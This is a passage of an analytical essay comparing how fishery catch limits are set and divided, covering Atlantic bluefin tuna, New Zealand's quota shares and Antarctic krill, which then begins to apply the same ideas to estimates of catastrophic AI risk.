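| 2026–2028, limit set by ICCAT | 48,403 t | 3,081.6 t |

The eastern multiplier was due to rise by 25% between 2023 and 2026, so the formula would have raised the limit even if the index had stayed constant. The 19.3% increase in the eastern limit therefore does not mean that the stock grew by that much.

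In the west, the rule called for a 6% cut, to 2,568 tonnes, but ICCAT's member governments agreed on a 13% rise, to exactly 120% of that figure. Under the procedure, they were supposed to base the limit on the rule unless the scientific committee found exceptional circumstances, which it had not done. ICCAT (2025) acknowledged this in its decision, but noted that a catch of up to 120% of the rule's limit does not count as an exceptional circumstance.

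That 120% was meant as a threshold for reacting to excess catches. According to a footnote in the protocol, smaller excesses carry the same potential harm as exceeding any other limit. ICCAT turned the threshold into the limit, which left no margin for excess catches. Any western catch above 3,081.6 tonnes in a year is now an exceptional circumstance. The margin had been useful in 2024, when boats caught 2,961 tonnes, 9% above that year's limit.

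The danger to the western stock may be small, because the limit is only 4% above the retuned figure. But ICCAT treated the new estimate inconsistently. If governments had accepted it, the retuned rule would have lowered the eastern limit to 45,191 tonnes. Without the estimate, the western limit would have been 2,568 tonnes. Governments chose the higher figure in the east and went above both figures in the west. In its press release, ICCAT (2025) nevertheless described both limits as based on the current management procedure.

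A dispute about which catches count could push the western total higher still. In ICCAT's *Letter from the United States Delegation Regarding Recreational Catches* (2026), the United States announced that from January 2026 it would report its recreational catch but no longer count it toward its quota. The European Union objected that the limit was calculated for all deaths from fishing. Marine Fish Conservation Network's *United States Action Threatens Atlantic Bluefin Tuna Management* puts the American recreational catch at 451 tonnes in 2024. If every country used its full quota and Americans caught another 451 tonnes recreationally, the western catch would be about 15% above the limit and 38% above what the rule allowed.

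ICCAT has promised to set the western limit for 2029–2031 strictly by the rule. It may change the rule first, however, because scientists and governments must finish reviewing it by 2028. They must then repeat the review every six years. ICCAT kept the eastern limit at 48,403 tonnes at its November 2026 meeting, as Europa Press' *La Xunta destaca que los acuerdos del ICCAT dan "estabilidad"* reported.

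### Fewer arguments, slower cuts

The main benefit is that governments can set a limit without first agreeing on how many tuna there are. Fishing companies also know their total for three years, and can expect the next one to be at most 35% lower.

The arguments continue. ICCAT reported "long and intense discussions" about the 2026–2028 limits and quotas, and the industry association Europêche complained that this decision had taken up almost all of the 2025 meeting. But governments followed the rule in the east, which received 94% of the total catch they set, even though the scientists disagreed about the new evidence.

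The drawback is that the caps slow the response to a collapse. In an invented example, the formula gives a limit of 40,000 tonnes when the index is 1.6. If the index then drops to 0.4 and stays there, the formula gives 4,000 tonnes, but the caps keep the limit much higher for years.

| | Formula alone | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|
| Before the collapse | 40,000 t | 40,000 t |
| First three-year period after it | 4,000 t | 26,000 t |
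| Second period | 4,000 t | 16,900 t |
| Third period | 4,000 t | 11,000 t |
| Fourth period | 4,000 t | 7,100 t |

The example overstates how well the rule works, because it assumes that the index shows the whole collapse immediately and that the stock stops shrinking despite the excess catch. It also leaves out a delay. The limit for 2026–2028 relies on data up to 2024, so a collapse that began in 2025 would not affect the limit until 2029 unless the scientists invoked the protocol.

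Politicians without a rule can be even slower to cut catches. When scientists' advice implied a 53% cut for northern cod in 1989, the Canadian minister cut the limit by 12%. If the bluefin formula called for a 53% cut, the limit would fall by 31% at the next revision and by another 17% three years later. Scientists tested the rule with the caps in place, so the simulations include the harm from slow cuts in the cases they covered.

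A collapse outside those cases is the greater danger. Norway and Russia lift their cap for Northeast Arctic cod when the stock is low, but the bluefin rule has no such exception. A faster cut is possible only through the exceptional-circumstances protocol, which requires scientists to recognize the collapse and governments to agree to cut more than the default 10%.

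## New Zealand: shares in tonnes and shares in percentages

The countries that fish for bluefin tuna divide each new catch limit by set percentages, but New Zealand first set its shares in tonnes. On 1 October 1986 its government introduced individual transferable quotas in most of its fisheries. These are rights to catch fish that the owners can sell or lease, and each was for a fixed number of tonnes a year, forever. Three and a half years later the government changed the rights to percentages of the catch limit, largely because it would have been expensive to correct an overestimate of the stock of one deep-sea fish.

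### Rights to a fixed tonnage

Mace and Sissenwine (1992), in *ITQs in New Zealand*, explain why officials chose fixed tonnages. Officials thought companies would find them more predictable. They also believed the first catch limits were cautious, so they expected to raise money by selling more quota later. In addition, they wanted to use the trading price of quota to decide how much to charge its owners each year. The government said it would change a catch limit by buying or selling quota at market prices.

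The government had to buy some quota before the system started. Boat owners had claims based on their past catches, and for 21 species the claims added up to more than the new catch limits. *Allocation, Trade and Holding of Quota*, a history of the quota system, describes two rounds of bidding. At the prices owners first asked, buying 60% of the required reduction would have cost NZ$100 million. The government bought part of it, then offered about 20% less in a second round and warned that it would cut any remaining excess without payment. It ultimately paid NZ$42.4 million for 15,700 tonnes and canceled another 9,500 tonnes. Owners who lost quota without payment got first claim on any future increase.

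Much of the money probably bought rights to fish that nobody was going to catch. Owners had claims to 12,200 tonnes of snapper, for example, but boats had landed only 8,600 tonnes the year before. The first 3,600 tonnes of the snapper reduction therefore lowered the claims without lowering the catch.

### Orange roughy

Orange roughy is a deepwater fish that replaces itself very slowly. Its long-term annual yield is only about 1.5–2.5% of the unfished biomass, compared with 10% for the invented stock in the first section. Scientists at first thought it was much more productive. On the Chatham Rise, east of the South Island, the catch limit was 32,800 tonnes. By 1991, scientists estimated that the sustainable catch there was 7,000 to 9,000 tonnes, about a quarter of the limit.

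Orange roughy gather in dense groups at predictable times and places, so, as with northern cod, catch rates did not reveal the stock's decline.

Mace and Sissenwine confirm that the Chatham Rise was one of the main reasons for the change to percentages. Buying back enough quota there could have cost the government more than NZ$100 million. Early plans included a fund for buybacks, financed by quota sales and the annual charges on owners. The government never set up the fund and spent the money on other things, although one published account described the fund as if it existed.

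A fund would not have held enough anyway. From 1986 to 1989 the government collected NZ$84.2 million from selling and leasing quota and about NZ$60 million in annual charges. It spent NZ$42.4 million on the first buy-back and roughly NZ$90 million on three years of fisheries research, management and enforcement. That left about NZ$12 million. After the first buy-back, the government never bought quota to lower a limit.

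### Who pays when the estimate falls

In the invented fishery, three users share a total of 7,000 tonnes, and a new survey lowers the total to 2,750. The table compares shares in tonnes with shares in percentages. The last column assumes each user sells quota back in proportion to its holding.

| | Fixed right | Percentage right after the cut | Fixed quota to buy back |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A (50%) | 3,500 t | 1,375 t | 2,125 t |
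| User B (30%) | 2,100 t | 825 t | 1,275 t |
| User C (20%) | 1,400 t | 550 t | 850 t |
| Total | 7,000 t | 2,750 t | 4,250 t |

The government received an average of NZ$3,000 a tonne for the orange roughy quota it sold or leased. At that price, buying back 4,250 tonnes would cost NZ$12.75 million. If the state doesn't pay, the users can still legally catch 7,000 tonnes.

Under fixed tonnages, taxpayers pay for an overestimate if the state buys back the excess quota. If it doesn't, the stock shrinks and future fishers bear the loss. The state gains from an underestimate, because it can sell the extra quota once scientists correct the figure. Under percentage shares, quota owners bear the losses and keep the gains.

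New Zealand's government made money from raising a catch limit when quota was fixed in tonnes, but avoided paying for a later cut by switching to percentages. In the first year of the tonnage system, it raised the limit for hoki, a whitefish, from 100,000 to 250,000 tonnes, partly because of a single sonar survey whose estimate later proved far too high. It sold or leased 131,000 tonnes of hoki quota for NZ$53.2 million. After the change to percentages, it lowered the limit to 200,000 tonnes, so a company that had bought 1,000 tonnes could now catch only 800.

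The new system took effect on 1 April 1990, about a year after the government announced it. The law divided the quota for each stock into 100 million shares, and the minister could now change a total without buying or selling quota. To win the industry's agreement, the government froze the annual charges for five years and promised to return the money as compensation for cuts. But the species most in need of cuts, such as orange roughy and hoki, also brought in most of the charges, so deeper cuts left less money for compensation. The industry sued for NZ$150 million, and the two sides settled out of court.

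### A healthy stock and a generous estimate

The owner of a percentage share has a reason to want more fish in the sea, because buyers will pay more for the share today if they expect higher totals in the future. An owner with a fixed tonnage has less reason to care, as long as the owner can trust the state to pay for any decline.

But percentage owners also gain from a high estimate of the stock. User A may catch 1,375 tonnes if scientists put the stock at 55,000 tonnes and 3,500 if they put it at 70,000, whichever figure is right. User A gets the extra 2,125 tonnes now, before overfishing leads to smaller catches.

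A secure share of the quota, even the whole of it, does not guarantee that its owner will want to conserve a slow-growing fish stock. The maximum sustainable yield of orange roughy is roughly 2% of the unfished biomass, and the logistic model implies that such a stock can never grow by more than about 8% a year. If prices and fishing costs stay the same, an owner who can earn 10% a year elsewhere makes more by catching the fish now and investing the money.

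After the change to percentages, the plan for orange roughy on the Chatham Rise was to lower the limit by 5,000 tonnes a year until it was sustainable. New assessments showed that this was too slow, but the industry kept opposing cuts, and the government postponed the schedule with the limit at 23,800 tonnes, still more than two and a half times the highest estimate of the sustainable catch. Companies had also complained that officials overestimated hoki stocks when selling them quota, and then that officials exaggerated the problems with orange roughy when trying to cut its catch limit. Both complaints may have been sincere, but they also served the companies' financial interests.

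### Paying for research and changing the totals

According to *Allocation, Trade and Holding of Quota*, percentage shares should also make owners more willing to pay for science, because owners now bear the uncertainty about future catch limits. I expect this to work best where owners think a new survey will find more fish.

 

In the early years, the state spent about NZ$30 million a year on research, management and enforcement. Quota owners paid about NZ$20 million a year in charges, but this money was not reserved for science. Mace and Sissenwine thought the research was inadequate for a system that depended on it so heavily. By 1991 officials were discussing whether to make users of the fisheries pay the costs of managing them.

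Poor data also meant that most catch limits stayed the same from year to year, even after shares became percentages. In 1989 scientists had estimated a constant sustainable yield for 110 stocks. The estimate was less than 90% of the catch limit for 82 stocks and more than 110% for only 7. Yet in the first 20 months of percentage shares, there were just three notable cuts: hoki, Chatham Rise orange roughy, and orange roughy on the Challenger Plateau, where the limit fell from 12,000 to 1,900 tonnes.

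The government now reviews selected stocks twice a year, and the latest round covered 22, according to the New Zealand Government's *Feedback sought on catch limits and sustainability* (2026). Regular reviews do not ensure large enough cuts. The government lowered the limits for tarakihi, a popular food fish, in 2018, 2019 and 2022, but the fishery did not recover as well as it had hoped. News Wire's *Tarakihi daily limit cut to 10 across New Zealand* (2026) reported that a new assessment put the east coast population at about 7.7% of its unfished size, below the 10% at which officials treat a fishery as collapsed. The minister cut the eastern commercial limit by 20%, less than any option he had put out for consultation.

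He cut the orange roughy limit much more sharply. The Ministry for Primary Industries' *Proposed spawning area closures to orange roughy fishing* (2026) gives a commercial limit of 2,321 tonnes for 2025–26 in the management area that includes the Chatham Rise, down from 4,752. Within that area, the limit for the east and south of the Rise fell from 2,755 tonnes to 324, according to Seafood New Zealand, an industry body. Because quota shares are percentages, the state did not have to buy back any quota to make this 88% cut.

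Scientists still don't know how many orange roughy there are. In *Stock assessment of Chatham Rise orange roughy in 2025*, Dunn, Datta and Doonan (2025) found that the sonar estimates of spawning fish were inconsistent. They could not find the cause, so they ran the assessment with two alternative indices. The campaign group Greenpeace reported the result as 8–18% of the original population, a range from collapsed to depleted.

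### A fee instead of a quota

Under both kinds of share, managers fix the total before the season, when they know least about that year's stock. In *Landing Fees vs Harvest Quotas with Uncertain Fish Stocks*, Weitzman (2002) argued that managers could do better by charging a fee on every tonne landed and letting fishers decide how much to catch.

The argument depends on fish becoming harder to find, and so more expensive to catch, as boats thin out a stock. Boats stop fishing when the cost of catching another tonne plus the fee exceeds the price. Suppose managers of the invented stock expect 70,000 tonnes and want to leave 63,000 in the sea. Fish sell for $3,000 a tonne, and catching a tonne costs $2,000 when 63,000 tonnes remain. A fee of $1,000 a tonne therefore makes boats stop at 63,000 tonnes. The table compares this fee with a quota of 7,000 tonnes.

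| Actual stock | Catch under the quota | Left in the sea | Catch under the fee | Left in the sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 t | 7,000 t | 68,000 t | 12,000 t | 63,000 t |
| 70,000 t | 7,000 t | 63,000 t | 7,000 t | 63,000 t |
| 55,000 t | 7,000 t | 48,000 t | 0 t | 55,000 t |

The fee produces constant escapement, the strategy that did badly in Memarzadeh and Boettiger's simulations when managers measured the stock with error. Under the fee, managers don't have to measure the stock, because crews stop when their own costs make further fishing unprofitable.

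Jaeger (2001), in *Comment on "Landing Fees versus Harvest Quotas with Uncertain Fish Stocks"*, accepted that Weitzman's result is correct for the model but objected that Weitzman had not stated the assumptions behind it. He also doubted that the result had much to do with the usual economic case for prices, since the fishers in the model have no differing decisions to coordinate. The advantage of fees seems to come from timing. A quota would do as well if managers could revise it during the season with the same information as the fishers.

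One assumption is that fishers know the stock better than the regulator does. Hansen, Jensen and Russell (2006), in *Prices versus Quantities*, doubt that this is generally true. Crews can update their expectations during the season, but each boat sees only its own catches, which vary widely, and the regulator may have started with a better estimate.

The model also requires costs to rise as the stock shrinks, and orange roughy shows that this assumption can fail badly. If the fish gather so tightly that a tonne costs the same to catch at any stock size, any fee low enough to make fishing worthwhile will leave it worthwhile down to the last school. Even if costs do rise, but only slightly, a price change can be dangerous. Suppose the price in the example rises by 10% and the fee stays the same. If the catch rate is proportional to the stock, boats stop at about 55,000 tonnes instead of 63,000.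 If it follows the stock only weakly, with the exponent of 0.3 used in the northern cod example, they can keep fishing down to about 39,500 tonnes, just below the stock's limit of 40,000.

Hannesson and Kennedy (2005), in *Landing Fees versus Fish Quotas*, tested the two instruments in simulations. Fees did better when the size of the stock was uncertain, as Weitzman had said, but quotas could do better when prices or the availability of fish to the boats were uncertain.

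A regulator may also misjudge what fishing costs. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003), in *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models*, applied a formula that Weitzman had derived for pollution in 1974:

advantage of a fee = v × (c − d) / (2 × c²)

Here v is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of an extra tonne, c is how fast that cost rises as the catch grows, and d is how fast the benefit of an extra tonne falls. The fee is better if c is larger than d. If c is small, a slight error in the fee changes the catch a great deal, which favors a quota. Jensen and Vestergaard found that the formula works for schooling fish such as herring, but might not work for fish such as cod, whose catching costs depend on the size of the stock. Hansen and Jensen (2017), in *Regulating fisheries under uncertainty*, combined several kinds of uncertainty and concluded that quotas are always better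 when what they call structural economic uncertainty dominates. They think most regulators face this kind of uncertainty.

Fees have another advantage over quotas when skippers cheat. In all but one of the fisheries that Hansen and colleagues list, illegal landings made up close to 20% of the total or more. Under a quota, illegal landings add to the legal catch. Under a fee, a skipper who hides some fish avoids paying the fee on them. But as long as he lands the rest legally, he still earns the price minus the fee on his last tonne, so hiding fish gives him no reason to fish longer. Hansen and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about compliance favors fees for fish whose catching costs depend on both the catch and the stock.

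Regulators have shown little interest in taxing catches. Jensen and Vestergaard cite a count from 2000 of about 55 fisheries under individual quotas and none under taxes. New Zealand does charge a fee within its quota system for fish that boats catch beyond their quota. The fee was meant to be high enough that nobody would seek out such fish, but low enough that crews would land them instead of dumping them. Officials had trouble finding that level. For some species, even a fee equal to the full landing price did not discourage fishing, because the companies that owned the boats also processed the fish and made their money from processing. The government still revises these fees, and *Tarakihi catch limits cut to support sustainability* (New Zealand Government, 2026) announced new rates for six stocks.

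## Antarctic krill: dividing a provisional limit between areas

New Zealand divides its catch limits among quota owners, whereas governments fishing around Antarctica divided a krill limit among areas of sea. They later let the division lapse, but the limit stayed in force. Krill are shrimp-like crustaceans a few centimeters long that gather in huge swarms. Penguins, seals, whales and fish eat them, and companies turn them into pet food, omega-3 supplements and feed for farmed fish. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), which has 27 members, manages the fishery. Its founding treaty requires it to protect both krill and the animals that depend on them.

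Nearly all the fishing takes place in the southwest Atlantic, which CCAMLR calls Area 48. The krill limits apply to four of its subareas: the Antarctic Peninsula (48.1), the South Orkney Islands (48.2), South Georgia (48.3) and the South Sandwich Islands (48.4).

### A calculated limit and a much lower one

CCAMLR has two catch limits for Area 48. The higher one, the precautionary catch limit, is 5.61 million tonnes a year, or 9.3% of the stock. *The fishery for Antarctic krill*, by Trathan, Friedlaender and colleagues, puts the stock at about 60.3 million tonnes, based on sonar surveys.

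Scientists choose the percentage by simulation. They run a model of the stock for 20 years, with random variation in births and the same catch every year, and look for the largest catch that meets two criteria:

- The spawning biomass has at most a 10% chance of falling below 20% of its unfished level during the 20 years.
- The median spawning biomass at the end of the 20 years is at least 75% of its unfished level.

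If the first criterion allowed a catch of 12% of the biomass and the second allowed 9%, the limit would be 9%. The second criterion is meant to protect the krill's predators. Its 75% level is halfway between an unfished stock (100%) and the 50% that gives the highest yield in the logistic model.

Trathan and colleagues caution that nobody has tested these rules empirically. The annual catch has never exceeded about 11% of the calculated limit, so nobody knows how the krill or their predators would respond to a catch of 5.61 million tonnes. The calculated limit has also changed. According to CCAMLR's fishery report, it was 1.5 million tonnes in 1991 and 4 million in 2000. In 2007, a new analysis of the 2000 survey, with revised model settings, lowered it to 3.47 million.

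The lower limit has stayed at 620,000 tonnes since 1991. CCAMLR calls it the trigger level because a catch above it was originally meant to trigger separate limits for the subareas. Members had agreed to this because they worried that boats might take the whole 1.5 million tonnes from a small part of Area 48. Since 2007 the trigger level has itself been a limit, which boats may not exceed until CCAMLR divides the calculated limit among smaller areas. CCAMLR endorsed a map of such areas in 2002 but has never agreed on how much krill boats may take from each.

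CCAMLR calculated the figure of 620,000 tonnes by adding together the highest yearly catch in each subarea up to that time, although these records fell in different years. Suppose boats caught 300,000 tonnes in one area and 50,000 in another in the same year, and some years later caught 100,000 in the first and 200,000 in the second. The two records add up to 500,000 tonnes, but the boats never caught more than 350,000 in a year. A limit set this way can be higher than the fleet's total catch in any previous year, and the krill fleet did not reach its limit until 2025.

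Trathan and colleagues say the trigger level has little scientific basis in any assessment of the stock. It does not fall if the krill decline, so it lacks the main feature of a harvest control rule. But it is so low that catching that amount would not endanger the stock as a whole even if the survey estimate were far too high. The calculated rate of 9.3% would allow a catch of 620,000 tonnes from a stock of about 6.7 million tonnes, so the estimate would have to be nine times too high before the trigger level exceeded that rate. For a stock with poor data, the Pacific groundfish formula would cut the catch this much only at a P* of about 0.14, far below the values groundfish managers use.

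### Ceilings that add up to 130%

Boats could still take all of a low total in one place, so in 2009 CCAMLR capped the share of the trigger level that could come from each subarea. CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-07* (2009) explains that the caps were meant to avoid disproportionate harm to predators, especially those that breed on land, while leaving boats some freedom because krill swarms move from year to year.

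The last column of the table shows what the ceilings would have been if CCAMLR had kept their proportions but made them add up to the total.

| Subarea | Ceiling | In tonnes | Scaled to add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Peninsula | 25% | 155,000 t | 119,200 t |
| South Orkney Islands | 45% | 279,000 t | 214,600 t |
| South Georgia | 45% | 279,000 t | 214,600 t |
| South Sandwich Islands | 15% | 93,000 t | 71,500 t |
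| Sum | 130% | 806,000 t | 620,000 t |

The extra 30% lets boats make up for a poor year in one subarea by catching more in another. In 2021 they caught nothing at South Georgia and 371,526 tonnes at the Peninsula and the South Orkneys together. Under the scaled ceilings, they would have had to stop at about 334,000 tonnes. In practice, boats also could not have caught the full total under the scaled ceilings, because CCAMLR's catch tables show no krill from the South Sandwich Islands in any season since 2000.

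The real ceilings still limited how much of the catch could come from any one subarea. Boats could take no more than a quarter of the total from the Peninsula. The two largest ceilings added up to 558,000 tonnes, so the fleet had to fish in at least three subareas to catch the full 620,000. But the ceilings did not spread the catch within a subarea, and fishing at the Peninsula came to center on the Bransfield Strait.

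Unlike the allocation keys in the earlier fisheries, these ceilings do not give anyone a right to fish. If four companies each held one as a quota, they could legally catch 806,000 tonnes between them. The system is safe only because CCAMLR also keeps a running total for the whole area and closes the fishery when it reaches 620,000 tonnes. Boats report their catches every five days, with reports due within two days. In 2025 the catch went over the limit by 4,917 tonnes, or 0.8%, about a day and a half of fishing at the July rate.

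### Before and after the division lapsed

CCAMLR decides by consensus, and in 2024 its members did not agree to renew the division, which expired at the end of that season. *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* (UA.News, 2026) reports that they adopted no new krill rules in October 2025 or October 2026. Boats may therefore take the 620,000 tonnes from any of the four subareas in the 2027 season too.

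The total remained in force, so the lapse was a natural test of the division's effect. The table gives catches in tonnes from CCAMLR's fishery report, which counts each season from 1 December of the previous year to 30 November.

| Season | Antarctic Peninsula | South Orkneys | South Georgia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling until 2024 | 155,000 | 279,000 | 279,000 | 620,000 |
| 2015 | 154,177 | 17,101 | 54,354 | 225,632 |
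| 2020 | 157,081 | 178,382 | 115,318 | 450,781 |
| 2023 | 153,587 | 184,836 | 85,780 | 424,203 |
| 2024 | 164,641 | 176,789 | 156,920 | 498,350 |
| 2025, without ceilings | 359,266 | 260,630 | 5,022 | 624,918 |

From 2015 to 2024 the total catch more than doubled, but the catch at the Peninsula stayed between 143,000 and 165,000 tonnes. In the first season without ceilings, the Peninsula catch more than doubled, to 2.3 times the old ceiling. CCAMLR closed the fishery on 1 August 2025, the first time boats had reached the trigger level. (Its fishery report misprints the year as 2026.) *The krill crisis* (Walters, 2026) reports that the fishery closed again on 12 August 2026, more than three months before the end of the season. In both years most of the catch came from waters north of the Peninsula and around the South Orkneys, according to The New Indian Express (2026).

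Monthly catches show that the Peninsula's ceiling had led the boats to move to South Georgia. In 2024 they fished at the Peninsula until May, by which time they had passed its ceiling, and then took nearly all of the South Georgia catch between June and September. In 2025 they could stay at the Peninsula, where they caught 97,741 tonnes in July alone, or 63% of the old annual limit there.

CCAMLR's scientists said that sea ice and natural shifts in the krill may also have affected where boats fished in 2025. But they said such a high catch at the Peninsula could not have occurred under the old division.

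The ceilings had probably been limiting the total catch too. With the Peninsula capped at 155,000 tonnes, boats would have needed 465,000 tonnes from the other subareas to reach the trigger level. In 2024 they caught about 334,000 there.

Voluntary restraint did not replace the ceilings. According to CCAMLR's report on its October 2025 meeting, some members recalled that the industry had promised to keep to the old division, which the fleet as a whole had not done. Chile said its industry had left the Peninsula once the catch there reached 155,000 tonnes. But Chilean boats took only about 1% of the Peninsula's catch that season, while Norwegian and Chinese boats took 92%. No country or company has a share of the krill limit, so the boats race to catch as much as they can before the limit is reached. A skipper who leaves a good fishing ground early gives up krill that a competitor can catch.

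The trigger level applies until CCAMLR agrees on a finer division of the catch, but the existing division between areas was temporary and needed regular renewal. When CCAMLR failed to agree on a renewal, the fleet could still catch the full 620,000 tonnes, without the division's restrictions on where. A safer default would have lowered the total whenever no division was in force. Without area ceilings, the total would have to be 155,000 tonnes to guarantee that boats take no more than that from the Peninsula. The division had therefore allowed a catch four times as large with the same protection there.

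### One percent of the krill

People disagree about whether the 2025 season did harm. Those who think the system held up can point to the total of 620,000 tonnes, which The Fish Site (2026) puts at about 11% of the calculated limit and less than 1% of the 63 million tonnes of krill estimated from a 2019 survey. A survey in 2000 gave a broadly similar biomass. Tina Schoolmeester of the environmental organization GRID-Arendal said in The New Indian Express that "the system is working", because fishing stops at the trigger level. China told CCAMLR that boats naturally gather where the krill are, and that this had caused no ecological damage at the Peninsula in 2025.

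The opposing argument is that the percentage depends on the area used to calculate it. *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica* (De Augustinis, 2026) quotes Matthew Savoca, a whale researcher at Stanford University, who objected that the 1% refers to a region about the size of Europe, while the boats concentrate on "two pinheads". Suppose, for illustration, that a sea holds 60 million tonnes of krill and boats catch 600,000, or 1%. If 360,000 of those come from a coastal area that holds 2 million tonnes, the boats take 18% of the krill there, which is the only krill within reach of penguins that have to return to their chicks.

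The effect of that 18% on predators depends on how fast currents bring in more krill. If currents carry in another 2 million tonnes every month, the fishing may barely affect the predators, but if the krill mostly stay where they are, the predators lose nearly a fifth of their food. Scientists know little about how krill move and how quickly a fished area refills, so neither a survey of the whole of Area 48 nor a catch total can show how much food the predators lose.

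Local krill fishing would most obviously harm penguins, which have to find krill near their colonies during the breeding season, roughly November to March. Boats took only 14% of the Peninsula's 2025 catch, or 51,000 tonnes, between December and March. That was nearly double the catch in the same months of 2024, so breeding penguins did face more competition, but most of the year's increase came in autumn and winter. Many companies also keep their boats away from the colonies in summer. The winter catch could still affect penguins if the krill do not return by spring.

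The evidence on fur seals is also hard to interpret. Schoolmeester cited research showing that pup counts at the two main colonies around the South Shetland Islands, just north of the Peninsula, fell by up to 90% between 2008 and 2023. This decline happened before the division lapsed, so the lapse cannot explain it. Earlier fishing might have contributed, since the Peninsula catch rose from about 2,600 tonnes in 2008, an unusually low year, to about 154,000 in 2023. Schoolmeester cautioned that fishing alone could not explain the decline, because the seals also face warmer water, shrinking sea ice and entanglement.

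CCAMLR has monitored krill predators since the 1980s, partly to separate the effects of fishing from those of the environment. Trathan and colleagues report that in 2003 CCAMLR recognized that the program probably couldn't do this at the catch levels of the time. The 2025 catch was more than five times as large, so its effects may be easier to detect, but the researchers call the monitoring of baleen whales, which also eat krill, totally inadequate. This weakens both China's claim and any claim to have seen damage, because a program that can't separate the effects of fishing from those of the environment can't show whether fishing did damage.

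CCAMLR's scientific committee advised in 2025 that the trigger level alone is not precautionary, because boats can concentrate their catch in one place, and that the catch urgently needed to be spread out. Some members replied that nobody had defined concentration or measured its effects. That is a fair criticism of the science but a weak reason to leave the catch undivided. The United States pointed out that the committee had accepted the catch limits on the understanding that CCAMLR would divide them between areas. The claim that 1% is safe therefore relied partly on a division that no longer exists.

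### Norway's proposal

Norway wants to replace the fixed limit with one that can rise or fall with the results of monitoring. In Mongabay's *Norway's proposal to double krill harvests raises tension at Antarctic conservation summit* (2025), Bjørn Krafft, a scientist with the Norwegian delegation, called the present limit "not based on scientific data". Mongabay reported that the 2025 version of the proposal would raise the Peninsula's limit from the old ceiling of 155,000 tonnes to 668,000, and the limit for the whole of Area 48 to nearly 1.2 million. The Peninsula's limit alone would then be higher than today's limit for all four subareas combined.

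The new total would still be only about 2% of the estimated biomass. Many CCAMLR members also recalled that their scientists had considered the Peninsula figure, 668,101 tonnes, to be based on the best available science, although members had disagreed about how to put it into practice. By that standard, the 2025 catch was only 54% of what the Peninsula could supply.

But the proposal would barely change the Peninsula's share of the total, which could be about 56%, compared with 57% in 2025, and the catch there could be 86% larger. Norway proposes spreading the catch within the Peninsula through smaller management units, seasonal limits and some protected areas. This could protect predators better than the old ceiling, which let boats take all 155,000 tonnes from one strait in a few months.

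Whether the scheme would protect krill predators depends on how well the limits for each unit and season match the needs of the animals there. Trathan and colleagues say those limits require up-to-date estimates of how much krill whales and other predators eat, and where and when they eat it. A pilot study has made a start on these estimates at the Peninsula, but similar work in the other subareas has only just begun. Many members wanted better monitoring and protected areas in place before any increase in the catch limit. Their caution makes sense because a catch of 668,000 tonnes would far exceed any that scientists have observed at the Peninsula, and current monitoring might not reveal damage until it was well advanced.

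## How large the AI risk total is said to be, and how much is tolerated

CCAMLR's members disagree about how the krill fishery affects penguins, but they start from the same survey of the krill. Governments that wanted to limit catastrophic risk from AI would have no such survey. They would also need to distinguish two totals that people often confuse. The tolerated total is the yearly probability of catastrophe that society would accept from all frontier AI activity, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose models. The actual total is the yearly probability of catastrophe that this activity creates.

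The tolerated total is a choice, like the P* that groundfish managers set, so research can't discover it. People can only estimate the actual total. A company that releases a model may think the risk is tiny, or it may think the risk is considerable and accept it. Outsiders can't tell which unless the company publishes both its risk estimate and the total it tolerates.

### Estimates of the actual total

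Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as they were. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance. The highest estimate, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

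Saeri and colleagues also cite a much lower figure from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. The last column of the table spreads each figure evenly over its period so that the figures can be compared, although the real risk probably varies from year to year as AI changes.

| Question | Period | Estimate | Constant yearly rate |
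|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% | About 0.04% |
| Catastrophe from dangerous capabilities | 5 years | 21.5% | 4.7% |
| Catastrophe from any of the 24 risks, if they are independent | 5 years | At least 89% | At least 36% |

An average of these rates would not answer any of the questions, because the questions concerned different outcomes. The tournament question was about extinction, whereas the Delphi study's threshold was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage or a comparable loss such as the collapse of democracy. These thresholds may not be equivalent, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. One very bad hurricane can cost $100 billion, and equating that sum with a million deaths values a life at $100,000.

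I calculated the 89% in the last row from the survey's lower bounds, and it is almost certainly not what the experts believe, because the risks overlap. Competition between developers, for example, causes harm by leading to unsafe systems, so the same disaster could count under both competition and dangerous capabilities. If the risks overlapped completely, the total would be only as high as the largest single risk, 21.5%. The survey is therefore compatible with an actual total anywhere from about 5% a year to well over a third. The list also includes environmental harm and unemployment, which could come from ordinary AI products as well as from frontier models.

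The panel's average of 21.5% has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%, but individual experts can disagree far more widely than that. Saeri and colleagues say their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

Engineers in other industries estimate the probability of an accident by listing the steps that lead to it, estimating the probability of each and multiplying. AI developers have barely begun to do this. xAI has published five steps by which someone could use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. If the probabilities of five steps were each uncertain by a factor of 3, and the errors were independent, their product would be uncertain by a factor of almost 12. That is a sigma of about 2.5, compared with the 2 that the Pacific council uses for its worst-studied fish.

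Waiting for more data helps less than it does in a fishery. If the true rate of catastrophe is 4.7% a year, the chance of five years without one is still 79%. At 0.04% a year, the chance is 99.8%. Five quiet years would therefore be only about 1.3 times as likely under the low estimate as under the high one, so they would do little to settle the argument. Smaller accidents and near misses could be more informative, but researchers would have to agree on how much each one should change the estimated risk of a catastrophe.

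The actual total also depends on what developers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI is a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. Amodei runs the developer Anthropic, so he has a stake in the claim that careful companies can make the risk small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) that only this claim could justify Anthropic's strategy, though he grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems. The Delphi experts' estimates partly support Amodei. When the experts assumed that people would take pragmatic precautions, the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to 5, but all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

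### Tolerances borrowed from other industries

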